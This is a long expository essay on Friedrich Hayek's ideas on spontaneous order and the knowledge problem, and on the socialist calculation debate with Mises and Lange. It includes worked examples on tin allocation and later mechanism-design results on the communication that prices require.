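# Hayek on rules, order and the limits of deliberately designed social orders

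## Hayek and the dispute over planned economies

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and political philosopher. He argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge a large society uses, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that such a society holds together through general rules that nobody designed as a whole. He developed the argument about knowledge in a dispute among economists over whether a single socialist planning authority could decide how a whole country uses its land, labour and machinery. He then spent some fifty years applying it to law, morals and government.

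### Life and works

Hayek grew up in Vienna, fought on the Italian front in the First World War, and took doctorates in law (1921) and political science (1923) at the University of Vienna. He learned economics there in the law faculty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*. The Nobel Foundation's biographical note, *Friedrich von Hayek* (1974), lists his later posts as director of a Viennese institute for research on trade cycles from 1927 and professor at the London School of Economics from 1931, the University of Chicago from 1950, and Freiburg in West Germany from 1962 to 1968.

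Hayek's first books dealt with money and the business cycle. He first took up the question of knowledge in "Economics and Knowledge", a lecture he gave in 1936 and published in 1937. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he attacked central planning as a threat to political freedom. He returned to the question of knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), where he described market prices as signals that let people adjust to facts they have never heard of.

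After that he wrote mostly about politics and law. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) restated the doctrines of classical liberalism, the tradition that wants general laws to bind the government and individuals to be free within them. Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982) first appeared as three volumes, in 1973, 1976 and 1979, and each volume defends one main claim:

- *Rules and Order*: a spontaneous order, which arises as many people follow certain rules, differs from an organisation, which someone arranges for a purpose, and the two need different kinds of rule.
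- *The Mirage of Social Justice*: "social justice" has a meaning only inside an organisation, where somebody hands out the shares.
- *The Political Order of a Free People*: a free society decays when one elected assembly both makes the general rules and directs the government.

The epilogue to the last volume, on how moral rules evolve, grew into *The Fatal Conceit* (1988).

Hayek started as a theorist of prices and ended by drafting a constitution. He explained that he first saw in economics how much people depend on facts they do not know, and that he later applied this insight to a much wider field. He also thought the division between the disciplines had done harm, because lawyers study rules without understanding the order those rules support, and economists study that order without understanding the rules on which it rests. His own early work had this gap. Barry (1982) points out in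 *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* that Hayek took institutions as given in his economics.

Readers disagree about whether the extension succeeds. Gray once thought that Hayek's writings contained incompatible positions, but in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* (1982) he came to see them as a coherent system based on one view of the mind and the limits of knowledge. Barry judges the account of the market largely successful and the account of law less so. He thinks Hayek blends an explanation of how order forms among people who follow given rules with an explanation of how the rules themselves survive by selection. Barry's doubt is serious, because evidence that prices coordinate traders is not yet evidence that the law a society has inherited is good.

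For about three decades after 1945, while governments followed policies associated with John Maynard Keynes, Hayek was, in Gray's account, an isolated critic of the age. Recognition came in 1974, when he shared the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. The citation covered money and economic fluctuations, which was Hayek's early field, and the "interdependence of economic, social and institutional phenomena".

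### The planning dispute, 1920 to 1945

In 1935 Hayek edited *Collectivist Economic Planning*, a volume of critical studies of socialism by Pierson, Mises and colleagues. In his introduction, he wrote that for more than half a century people had believed that deliberate regulation of social affairs must do better than "the apparent haphazard interplay of independent individuals". Yet the debate, he argued, had dealt almost entirely with whether socialism was just and whether people had the character to make it work. Hardly anyone had asked whether a plan would achieve its aim if everybody faithfully carried it out.

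Hayek attributed the neglect to a confusion between engineering and economics. An engineer who wants the most metal from a given quantity of ore has a single purpose, but someone who directs a whole economy has many purposes that compete for the same resources. If one method of growing a country's food leaves more land for other uses and another leaves more labour, nobody can tell which has saved more without a common standard of value. Or suppose that training a doctor costs three times as much as training a teacher. A country that needs one more doctor more urgently than one more teacher may still do better to train three teachers. Such choices arise under any economic system, and the dispute was over whether a central planner could make them sensibly.

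Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973), Hayek's mentor in Vienna, opened the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), written in German. According to Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, he began the essay as a reply to Otto Neurath, a philosopher and social scientist who favoured an economy without money. Mises published a book on socialism in 1922, and the essay appeared in English in Hayek's 1935 volume. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in defence of socialism in 1936, and Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945.

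For a long time many economists thought that Lange had won, as the American economist Robert Heilbroner, himself a socialist, recalled in *The New Yorker* in September 1990. In the same article he conceded that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues list several articles since 2010 that reopen the dispute, including two by the economist Duncan Foley in 2020. Boettke and colleagues are partisans of Mises and attribute these articles to a lapse of memory, but by their own chronology opinion has swung at least twice.

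### What Hayek meant by order

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek defines order as a state of affairs in which many elements are related in such a way that knowing one part of the whole lets us form expectations about the rest that are correct, or at least likely to prove correct. This is more general than the everyday senses of tidiness or command. A visitor who watches the traffic in a strange town for ten minutes can predict which side of the road the next car will be on, but not who will be driving it or where it is going. The traffic has order in Hayek's sense, and she can recognise it without knowing whether a statute or a habit produced it.

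Order, on this definition, varies in how many predictions it allows and how reliable they are. A pattern may allow a few predictions that almost never fail, or many that come true only fairly often. Hayek placed the market towards the less certain end, since it gives people only a certain probability that things will turn out as they expect. But he claimed that nothing else could coordinate so many activities that depend on scattered knowledge.

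The elements of a society are people, and the most important thing for each to predict is what the others will do. A baker buys flour before she has met tomorrow's customers, and her plan works if her expectations about them match their intentions. For Hayek, social order is this matching of plans and expectations.

Hayek's definition of order does not require a designer. He thought people found this hard to accept because they had always pictured order as the work of an arranging mind, which is also why the word appealed to authoritarians and put off friends of liberty. The definition also makes no judgement of value. Prisons and caste systems have order, so proving that a society has order, or that its order arose without a designer, does not show whether the society is good. Hayek did not deny this. He thought that most people's preference for a larger income over a smaller one is enough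 to give a trading society some kind of order, but that this order is beneficial only if people also follow rules about what they may and may not do.

### Constructivist rationalism and the tradition against it

Hayek opposed what he called constructivist rationalism, the belief that "all social institutions are, and ought to be, the product of deliberate design". He disputed the historical claim, that all institutions are designed, by pointing to institutions such as language, morals, money and the market, which grew without an inventor. He disputed the policy claim, that they ought to be designed, by arguing that a society which made everything depend on design would have to give up much of the knowledge its members now use. Only the argument about knowledge answers someone who accepts that money and language grew by accident but still wants experts to replace them with something better.

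Hayek traced the belief to the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650), who resolved to accept as true only what he could derive from clear and distinct premises. Followers who applied this test to conduct concluded that any custom nobody could justify by explicit reasoning was mere superstition. Hayek admitted that Descartes himself had drawn no such moral or political conclusions. He attributed those to Thomas Hobbes, who explained society as the product of a contract, and later to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Voltaire summed up the view: "if you want good laws, burn those you have and make new ones". In England Hayek blamed Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, who judged laws by the sum of pleasure and pain they produce. He considered socialism the noblest and most influential offshoot of the same error, and proposals for social justice another, as Kukathas (1998) notes in *Hayek, Friedrich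 August von (1899–1992)*.

Hayek's charge is rather sweeping as intellectual history. Few reformers have held that *all* institutions come from design, and that view is easier to refute than the modest one that people should redesign particular institutions when they know enough. His charge is also easy to misread as hostility to reason. He called himself a rationalist, if that meant wanting to make reason as effective as possible, and held that one of the tasks of reason is to work out how far its control should extend.

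The charge makes Hayek's position easier to test than those of most political philosophers. He maintained that socialists and their opponents ultimately disagree about facts and logic rather than values. If so, evidence about what planners can and cannot do should count heavily for or against him.

Hayek saw his intellectual ancestors as Bernard Mandeville, David Hume, Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson in the eighteenth century, and Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, in the nineteenth. From them he took the idea of a class of things between the natural and the artificial. Ancient Greek writers had divided things into those two classes, but "artificial" could mean either whatever results from human action or only what results from human intention. A language is artificial in the first sense and natural in the second. Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher, described this in-between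 class in 1767, writing that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hayek usually shortened the phrase to "the result of human action but not of human design".

Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, retells an example of Hayek's. People cross a field by the easiest route, and each walker tramples the grass a little, which makes the route easier for the next. Eventually a path forms, though no one set out to make one.

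Members of this tradition drew different conclusions from such cases. Barry reports that Menger thought customary law had often harmed the common good and that legislators had often changed it for the better. In Menger's view, an institution's origin did not determine its worth.

### Outcomes, commands and rules

People who argue over whether a society can be designed may mean any of three things, and Hayek's argument applies differently to each. A city government that wants better housing might try to fix an outcome, such as a flat of eighty square metres at a set rent for every family of four. It might command particular people, for instance by ordering one builder to put up forty flats on a certain plot by spring. Or it might lay down a general rule, such as requiring anyone who builds in the city to leave a certain amount of light to the neighbours' windows.

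Hayek's argument is strongest against attempts to design outcomes. To secure a given result for every family, the government would have to know or control everything that result depends on, and Hayek held that no authority ever does. He wrote that in a spontaneous order we cannot satisfy our wishes about the position of particular people or groups without upsetting the order as a whole.

Hayek accepted commands inside a firm or an army, and he called organisation the most powerful way to coordinate people for many limited tasks. He objected to the single command that an authority issues to someone who otherwise acts on his own knowledge. A builder, for example, has weighed the cost of bricks, the state of the ground and the skill of his carpenters, and other people have fitted their plans to his. An official who overrides him usually knows less about these things. Hayek concluded that isolated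 commands "can never improve but must disrupt" a spontaneous order. "Never" looks too strong, because an official may know something that the builder does not, or that the builder has no reason to care about. Barry notes that Hayek himself accepted a possible role for collective action against pollution.

The argument has least force against general rules. The rule about light leaves the builder free to use everything he knows, and the people who wrote it need to foresee only what kind of city it will tend to produce, not who will live where. Hayek held that people had gradually learned to improve the rules they inherited, and he found it at least conceivable that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on deliberately made rules. Against a reformer who wanted to rewrite all the rules at once, he needed the further argument that inherited rules reflect the experience of generations in a form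 nobody can fully state. That is a claim about how rules come to be, and it needs separate evidence.

The boundaries between the three are not always sharp. A ceiling on rents applies to every landlord, so it has the form of a general rule, but its purpose is to fix an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly treats the difference between planned and spontaneous orders as a matter of degree, because even a dictatorship is partly the unintended result of what many people do. Hayek's test was that the rules of a spontaneous order must apply to an unknown number of people and cases and must serve no particular purpose. On most readings, a rent ceiling meets only the first of these conditions.

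The answer to almost every later question about Hayek depends on which of the three is at issue. Someone who thinks that no ministry could set the output of every steelworks can consistently want parliament to reform property law, as Hayek did. And a legislature's excellent record of making general rules is not evidence that it could run the steelworks.

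## Why a planner lacks the knowledge it needs

A planner who runs a whole economy has to compare the costs of different ways of making things. Mises, Lange and Hayek agreed on this but disagreed about where the figures for the comparison could come from.

### Mises on calculation without prices

In the socialist society Mises imagined, the state owns every factory and mine, but people may trade their rations and use money to do so. If they exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, the officials who hand out tobacco can observe that rate and use it. Consumer goods can therefore have prices, but blast furnaces cannot, because the state owns them all and never sells one.

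The planner's problem arises when there are several ways to reach the same end. In one of Mises's examples, a community could use a watercourse to generate electricity, extend a coal mine, or make better use of the energy in the coal it already digs. Each project takes a different mix of materials, labour and time. A farmer choosing between more pasture and more hunting can weigh the two in his head because both processes are short. Nobody can do that for a power supply, so the planner needs a common unit for adding up materials, labour and time. In a market economy, money prices provide that unit, and a firm that cannot cover its costs at those prices learns that others have found a better use for the same inputs.

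Mises argued that choosing sensibly among complicated production methods requires a common unit for valuing inputs, and that only money prices supply one. Inputs have prices only where people exchange them, and under full socialism nobody does. The planner would therefore keep the factories running without ever finding out whether a given method uses up more value than it produces.

Joseph Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, a postscript to Mises's essay, insists that Mises meant a socialist economy is literally impossible, and that planners' lack of decentralised knowledge is a different and weaker objection. On that reading, one workable way of valuing capital goods without private owners would refute the argument. The step from requiring exchange to requiring private ownership also looks weak. Exchange needs several independent holders who may trade, and the managers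 of state firms could perhaps fill that role if the state let them buy and sell machinery among themselves. Mises observed that state and municipal enterprises can calculate well enough while markets surround them.

### Lange's planning board

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) accepted Mises's point that a socialist state needs prices for its capital goods, but he did not think the prices had to come from a market. A firm in a competitive market treats prices as fixed and decides only how much to buy, make and sell. Lange argued that firms could do the same if a board announced the prices.

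His scheme works like this:

1. A Central Planning Board publishes a price for every input except labour. It may pick the first set at random.
2. Consumers spend their incomes as they like, and workers choose their jobs.
3. Managers follow two rules. They combine inputs so that the average cost is as low as possible, and they expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for.
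4. The board looks at what ran short and what piled up. It raises the price of the first and lowers the price of the second, and the cycle starts again.

Lange's scheme is attractive because the board needs to know so little. It doesn't have to ask why a manager wants copper, because a shortage of copper shows that the price was too low. Lange also expected two gains over capitalism, summarised in Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Incomes would be more equal because nobody would live off capital, and long-term investment would no longer swing with short-term opinion.

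Lange built on the American economist Fred Taylor, who had proposed that the state keep tables of the value of each input. Don Lavoie, in a 1985 passage quoted by Econlib (2012), objected that these tables already contain the knowledge that competitive bidding puts into prices, so Taylor had assumed that the hard part was already done. The objection is weaker against Lange, whose planning board starts without this knowledge and corrects its mistakes. A critic of Lange has to show that this correction would work badly.

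### Hayek's reply to Lange

In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Hayek conceded that planners could eventually find the right prices by trial and error if conditions stayed the same. But conditions in a real economy change every day, so what matters is how quickly and precisely prices adjust.

Market prices change when people on the spot learn something, whereas the prices set by Lange's planning board would change only after managers had reported, officials had checked the reports and someone had published a new list. Hayek noticed that Lange never specified how often this would happen. In one place Lange has the board adjusting prices at the end of an accounting period, and in another constantly. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so a sudden shortage in one town could not raise the price there, and nobody would have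 a reason to pay extra for a quick delivery.

For some goods the method hardly applies. Shipyards, builders and makers of heavy machinery mostly work to individual orders, so they have no stocks whose shortages or surpluses could guide the board. The board would have to examine every tender itself, which would mean doing the firms' work.

Lange's rule that managers must treat prices as constant causes another problem. Suppose a manager is sure that copper will be more expensive next month. If he obeys the rule, he ignores what he knows. If he stocks up instead, he profits from the board's delay in raising the price, and it is unclear who should pay when he guesses wrong.

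Hayek's most important objection is that Lange's scheme requires managers to produce at the lowest cost as if that cost were already known. But the cheapest method "has to be discovered", sometimes almost daily, and often by someone other than the person running the existing plant. In a market, the discoverer can set up a business at his own risk and undersell the others. Where the board fixes prices, he must first convince the board that he is right, and he cannot prove it by trying. Hayek granted, for the sake of this argument, that socialist managers would be as able and as eager as private ones, so the objection does not depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest.

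The complaint about slowness is much weaker now that a board could collect reports hourly, but the complaints about made-to-order goods and newcomers are as strong as before. Lange could have met them by letting managers bargain over special orders and letting newcomers undercut the official price, but each change would have taken some price-setting away from the board. He did not defend the scheme at length in the years that followed. Kowalik (1987), who edited two talks Lange gave to a student club in 1942, reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange wrote almost nothing on the theory of socialism between 1938 and 1947.

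### The argument of 1937 and 1945

Hayek's reply to Lange rested on a more general point, which he had first made in "Economics and Knowledge". Economists of the time deduced prices from "data" about tastes and techniques, and Hayek asked to whom these data were supposed to be given. In house building, for example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, while families save to buy a certain number. If the two numbers match, everyone can carry out their plans, though nobody in this example knows both. Hayek called this the division of knowledge, thought it at least as important as the division of labour, and complained that economists had neglected it completely.

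Hayek held that people's expectations tend to come into line, but admitted that economists were still "pretty much in the dark" about when and how this happens. He based his confidence on the observation that prices tend to correspond to costs. The case against the planner therefore rests on different grounds from the case for the market. Someone could accept that no planner can have the knowledge it needs and still want evidence that markets make good use of that knowledge.

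Hayek's mature argument is in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He asked which system makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have: one that tries to move all of it to a single authority, or one that gives each person the little extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to those of others. The argument, supplemented by his other writings, has five premises.

1. The relevant knowledge is dispersed, so that each person has a part and nobody has the whole. Taken alone, this shows only that a planner must collect knowledge before using it, as a census office does.
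2. Much of it concerns passing local circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half empty or a machine standing idle. Hayek admitted that a panel of experts might be best at scientific knowledge. Local facts are different, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the differences may be just what the decision turns on. He needs this premise for the conclusion that the person on the spot should decide.
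3. Much of it is tacit: people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. This blocks the reply that the planner could simply ask everyone. Without it, honest and thorough reporting might be enough.
4. It changes constantly. A planner who took a perfect inventory on Monday would be out of date by Wednesday. This premise supports the conclusion that speed matters, and it is the main one that counts against Lange's periodic price lists.
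5. Some of it comes to exist only through competition. If this is true, even a planner who could read every mind would lack something, because nobody yet has the knowledge in mind. Hayek needs it to show that imitating a market falls short of having one.

Hayek also concluded that prices give people the information they need about the rest of the economy. The person on the spot knows his own surroundings, but almost anything elsewhere in the economy might affect what he ought to do. He does not need to know why screws of one size have become hard to get, only how much harder they are to get than the other things he could use instead. A price gives him this in a single number.

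Hayek stated the premises about dispersal, local facts and change outright in 1945. He did not use the word "tacit" there, although Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes the local knowledge in the essay as often tacit. The closest he came in his writings on planning was a 1935 remark that much of what an engineer knows is a way of thinking that lets him find solutions quickly when circumstances change. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi gave the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance by steering into each fall. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn he needs varies inversely with the square of his speed. Few cyclists know this, and learning the formula would not keep a beginner upright.

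If some of what people know is tacit, their written reports will leave things out. But tacit knowledge can still pass from one person to another, as when apprentices learn by watching and copying. A planner who learned by observing what people do, instead of relying on their reports, would therefore avoid part of the difficulty.

Hayek developed the fifth premise in a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". He compared competition to a race or an examination, which nobody would bother to hold if they knew the result beforehand. A rival who tries a cheaper process, a new product or a shop in an unlikely street finds out whether it pays, and until he tries, that fact does not exist for anyone to report. Hayek had given some support for this in his 1945 essay, where he cited businessmen's experience that firms with the same equipment produce at very different costs and that keeping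 costs down takes constant effort.

"Only through competition" is probably too strong, since state laboratories and army engineers discover things too. But competition also gives people a chance to prove themselves right when everyone in charge disbelieves them, which is enough to support Hayek's point about newcomers. The premise is also hard to test, as he acknowledged in the lecture, because measuring how much competition has discovered in a real market would require knowing the facts independently of competition.

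### Too much to compute, or never there to compute with

The term "knowledge problem" covers two different claims. The first is that a planner with all the data might still be unable to work out the answer, and the second is that the planner will never have the data.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto illustrated the first claim with a calculation that Hayek quotes, in which 100 people and 700 goods require 70,699 equations. The planner must find how much of each good every person gets, which makes 70,000 unknowns, and the prices of 699 goods in terms of the remaining one. For forty million people and 5,000 goods, the same formula gives about 200 billion equations. In 1935 Hayek thought that an advanced society would need to solve at least hundreds of thousands of simultaneous equations at each moment, and that nobody could solve them in a lifetime with the methods of the day.

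That claim depends on the state of technology, and faster computers weaken it. Hayek's other claims of 1935 do not depend on technology in the same way. To match a market, he argued, the planner would have to list every machine and every batch of goods individually, with its wear, its location and the cost of moving it. The planner would also need to know what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices, which past sales cannot show. Some of the technical knowledge does not yet exist in a form that could be listed.

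By 1945 Hayek no longer argued from the difficulty of the arithmetic. He opened "The Use of Knowledge in Society" by granting that with complete information, the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. He called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the facts could find the market's solution, but objected that no such mind exists.

Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, combines the two claims in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. He reports a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that planners would need 30,000 years, even with computers, to finish a detailed and consistent plan for the coming year. Maltsev adds that 30,000 years of computing would not have been enough. A better computer would solve the computational problem in Fedorenko's joke, but it could not supply what Maltsev says is missing,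 at least on the usual understanding of what computers do. The Soviet state set some 22 million prices amid chronic shortages, but that record is consistent with both claims, and also with the simpler explanation that a dictatorship rewarded the wrong things.

"Never given" covers both facts that are scattered and facts that nobody has yet discovered. Better reporting or more sensors would give a planner more of the scattered facts, but no amount of reporting can supply the undiscovered ones, so a defender of planning has to answer the two problems separately.

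### Three users of tin

In Hayek's best-known example, a new use for tin appears somewhere or a mine closes. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing which of the two happened.

Suppose three firms each use 100 kg of tin a month. Each could switch to a substitute at some extra cost. For a can maker, a kilogram of tin is worth 4 more than the best substitute, for a solder maker 7 and for a maker of bearings 12. Mines supply 300 kg at a price of 3, and all three firms buy. Then a mine fails and 200 kg remain. The loss depends on who goes without:

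| Who gives up tin | Monthly loss |
|---|---|
| The can maker gives up 100 kg | 400 |
| The solder maker gives up 100 kg | 700 |
| The bearing maker gives up 100 kg | 1,200 |
| Each firm gives up a third | 767 |

At a price of 3 the firms still want 300 kg, so some of them offer more. Once the price passes 4, the can maker is better off with the substitute and stops buying. The other two firms want the 200 kg that is left. Any price between 4 and 7 gives this result, which is the cheapest way to allocate the tin. Where the price settles within that range affects how much the mines earn, between 800 and 1,400, but not who gets the tin. The can maker needed to know only the price of tin and that the substitute was better for him above 4, not that a mine had failed or that anybody makes bearings.

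To do the same by command, a board would have to know that the can maker's figure is the lowest of the three. It could ask, but if it gives tin to whoever reports the greatest need, every firm has a reason to exaggerate. In a market the can maker has no such reason, because he would end up paying 5 for something worth 4 to him. His figure of 4 also depends on the price of the substitute and on what his engineers come up with next. If the substitute becomes more expensive, so that tin is worth 8 to him, then the solder maker should switch instead. In a market the price climbs to between 7 and 8 and the solder maker switches. The board would have to hear about the change, work out what it means for cans and reverse its order.

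The argument so far counts only against a planner who issues commands, and Lange's board issues none. When the board sees a shortfall of 100 kg, it raises the price from 3 to 5, and the can maker switches. The board has found the right firm without learning any of the three figures, so Hayek's example, in this simple form, does not refute Lange.

Under Lange's scheme, the price of tin stays at 3 until the board revises its list, and someone has to ration the tin. Rationing it in equal shares costs 767 a month, compared with 400 for the market's solution. If the board overshoots and sets the price at 8, the can maker and the solder maker both switch away from tin, 100 kg goes unsold, and the loss is 1,100. The scheme also delays new ideas. An outsider with an idea for making solder with half the tin could start selling cheaper solder next week in a market, but under Lange's scheme he must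 first persuade the board to lower the price of solder.

### When prices mislead

Mises already knew that money calculation leaves some things out. Someone who works out whether a waterworks will be profitable counts the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil only to the extent that tourists stay away. The same can happen in the tin market. Suppose the can maker's substitute is a coating that leaves waste in a river and costs the fishermen downstream 5 for every kilogram of tin it replaces. The true cost when the can maker switches is then 9 per kilogram, so the solder maker, whose cost is 7, should switch instead. At market prices the can maker still switches, and the month's loss is 900 instead of 700.

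A charge on the waste would fix this. If the can maker has to pay 5 for the harm, tin becomes worth 9 to him, the price rises to between 7 and 9, and the solder maker switches. Officials need to know the value of the damage to the fishing, but nothing else about tin. That value may be hard to find, since clean rivers have no market price. Mises thought such goods were easier to take into account because people could weigh them directly. He is probably right when one person is judging one waterfall, but this is much less clear when thousands of people disagree about a river.

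Speculation can also make prices misleading. Suppose traders hear a rumour that a second mine will close, and buy 100 kg to store. Only 100 kg now reaches the users, the price goes above 7, and the solder maker switches at a cost of 700. If the rumour is false, he has spent this money for nothing, and he had no way to tell, because the price would look the same to him if the mine had really closed. Hayek admired that users need not know the cause of a price change, but here their ignorance hurts them. His defenders can answer that traders who store tin on a false rumour lose money when they sell, and that traders who are right help everyone by saving tin for a worse month. This answer works when the price soon corrects, but less well for shares or houses, where people may buy for years mainly because they expect others to go on buying.

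"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets", a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, shows that prices cannot reflect everything research could reveal if research costs money, even if every trader is rational. If an asset's price did reflect all of it, traders could learn it from the price for free, so none of them would do research. The price would then have nothing to reflect, and research would become very profitable. The market can settle only where prices reveal part of what researchers know and leave them enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

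In their model one can say exactly how much. Let *v* be what the asset will turn out to be worth, *c* the cost of research and *a* a measure of how much traders dislike risk. When some traders do research and others only watch the price, the two groups do equally well if

Var(*v* | price) / Var(*v* | research) = e^(2*ac*)

The left side is the ratio of the price-watchers' remaining uncertainty to the researchers'. If *ac* is 0.05, the price-watchers' variance is about 10.5 per cent higher. As research gets cheaper, the ratio falls towards 1 and the price reveals almost everything.

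The Grossman–Stiglitz result means that a price cannot perfectly summarize everything anyone knows. Hayek had not claimed quite that much. In 1945 he said that adjustments to price changes are probably never perfect, and that it was marvel enough if people move in the right direction. In his tin example, the three firms know what tin is worth to them and use the price only to learn what others would pay, so the result matters more for assets whose value a buyer has to guess. It even supports one of Hayek's points, since his arbitrageur earns a living from price differences that others have missed and would give up if there were none. But it also means there is no guarantee that traders will do the right amount of research.

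Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept most of Hayek's economics but reject the politics he drew from it. In "Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm" (2017), they treat the market, like Hayek, as a procedure for processing information that no participant holds in full. But because prices carry information, traders try to infer other people's knowledge from them, and when many traders do so at once they can drive prices away from the facts and set off a crisis. How well such a procedure works depends on its rules and the conditions under which people run it. They conclude that Hayek's description of the market does not by itself support leaving it alone.

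They are right about the logic. The five premises concern an authority that tries to decide what everybody does with their tin. The premises do not rule out a bank regulation or a charge on river waste, which leaves those decisions to the users. Hayek's best answer is that regulators lack knowledge too, so anyone proposing an intervention has to show that it can work without the local facts. Some price caps fail this test. If a government capped the price of tin at 3 after the mine failed, the firms would want 300 kg but only 200 kg would be available, and an official would have to decide who goes without, knowing none of the three figures. The charge on waste passes if somebody can make a fair estimate of the harm.

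## What theorems and market experiments show

Hayek's 1945 argument depends on how much people would have to report to a planner and how little they need to learn from a price, but he measured neither. From 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz and others, later including computer scientists, worked out ways to measure both. Experimenters instead set up small markets, assigned every trader's values and costs, and measured how much of the possible gain the traders achieved.

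### Proving that a plan is efficient

In the tin market example, after the mine has failed, somebody proposes giving 100 kg each to the solder maker and the bearing maker and nothing to the can maker. He can prove that this is the best use of the tin without learning the firms' figures of 4, 7 and 12. He announces a price of 5 with the proposal and asks each firm whether it would choose its proposed share at that price. The can maker agrees because tin is worth only 4 to him, and the other two agree because it is worth more than 5 to them. If all three agree, no firm that gets tin values it below 5 and no firm that goes without values it above 5, so moving tin between them cannot help.

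In what economists call verification, an imaginary announcer who knows everything publishes a message that includes a proposed allocation. Each person accepts or rejects the message based only on his own situation. The method works if every possible set of circumstances has a message that everyone accepts, and if unanimous acceptance guarantees that the allocation is efficient, meaning here that no other allocation has a greater total value. The message space is the set of messages the announcer might need. Economists measure its size in bits or, when messages contain quantities that vary continuously, by how many numbers a message must hold.

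The announcer is imaginary but useful in proofs. However people communicate to find an efficient allocation, he could read out the whole transcript and ask each person to confirm their own lines. Verifying therefore never takes more communication than finding, so the minimum needed for verification is also a minimum for any market, ministry or auction that finds an efficient allocation.

Segal's (2006) survey of this work, *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, starts with one object and two people who each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, but two are enough to decide who should have the object. The first person says whether his value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second then says who should have it. No procedure can do better in the worst case. When both people value the object at 2, the only price they will both accept is 2, and the same goes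 for the other values, so any procedure needs at least four different messages, which take two bits.

### Competitive prices in the simplest economies

In the 1970s Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, looked for the smallest message space for a whole economy. They assumed the economy was convex, which roughly means that goods can be divided as finely as people like, and that the more someone has of one good, the less of the others he would give up to get more of it. In such an economy the announcer can publish a list of prices and trades, and each person accepts if his trade is the best he can afford.

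With *L* goods and *N* people, this takes *N*(*L* − 1) numbers. There are *L* − 1 prices, since one good can serve as the unit, and *L* − 1 trades for each person except the last. Each person's trade in the remaining good follows from his budget, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. For the 100 people and 700 goods in Pareto's calculation, the total is 69,900. Describing even one person's preferences completely could take infinitely many numbers, because his willingness to swap one good for another may change with every quantity he holds.

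Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved that no procedure can verify that an allocation is efficient using fewer numbers than competitive pricing does. James Jordan later proved that competitive pricing is the only procedure that uses so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out.

These results need two conditions. The first rules out dictatorship. Economists usually call an allocation efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and giving everything to one person passes that test without any communication. The second condition stops people from packing many numbers into one. Somebody could combine 0.199 and 0.999 by alternating their digits, which gives 0.199999. But a receiver who hears 0.200000 instead will unpack it as 0.200 and 0.000, so a tiny error in the message causes a large error in the second number.

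The older textbook theorems had not settled this question. They showed that competitive markets are efficient and that someone who has all the facts can calculate prices to support any efficient allocation. But a planner with all the facts could impose the allocation directly, without prices. The results of the 1970s are closer to Hayek because they start from facts scattered among many people, though they concern only checking prices that somebody has already found. Segal reports that in some problems finding the answer takes exponentially more communication than checking it.

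### Why every efficient procedure reveals prices

Many economic decisions are not convex. A government cannot sell half a radio licence, and a licence for the north of a country may be worth much more to a company that also holds the south. Suppose a telephone company needs both licences and would pay 10 for the pair but nothing for one. A local station could use either, at a value of 6, and a second licence would add nothing. The best allocation gives both to the telephone company. No pair of separate prices will bring this about, because each licence has to cost at least 6 to put off the station, and the pair then costs at least 12. These price lists do work:

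| Licences | Worth to the telephone company | Price to the telephone company | Worth to the station | Price to the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| South only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

At these prices the telephone company buys the pair, the station can do no better than buy nothing, and the seller cannot earn more than 8 from any other sale. Prices that meet these conditions are called supporting prices. They may differ between buyers, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its parts.

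Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the allocation with the greatest total value must also reveal supporting prices. This is true even if everyone is honest, so the result doesn't depend on incentives.

The sale of a single painting shows why. If the bidders' answers leave open that one values it at 7 and the other at 6, nobody can safely give it to the second bidder. The questions have to continue until they establish a price, a number that separates the two bidders.

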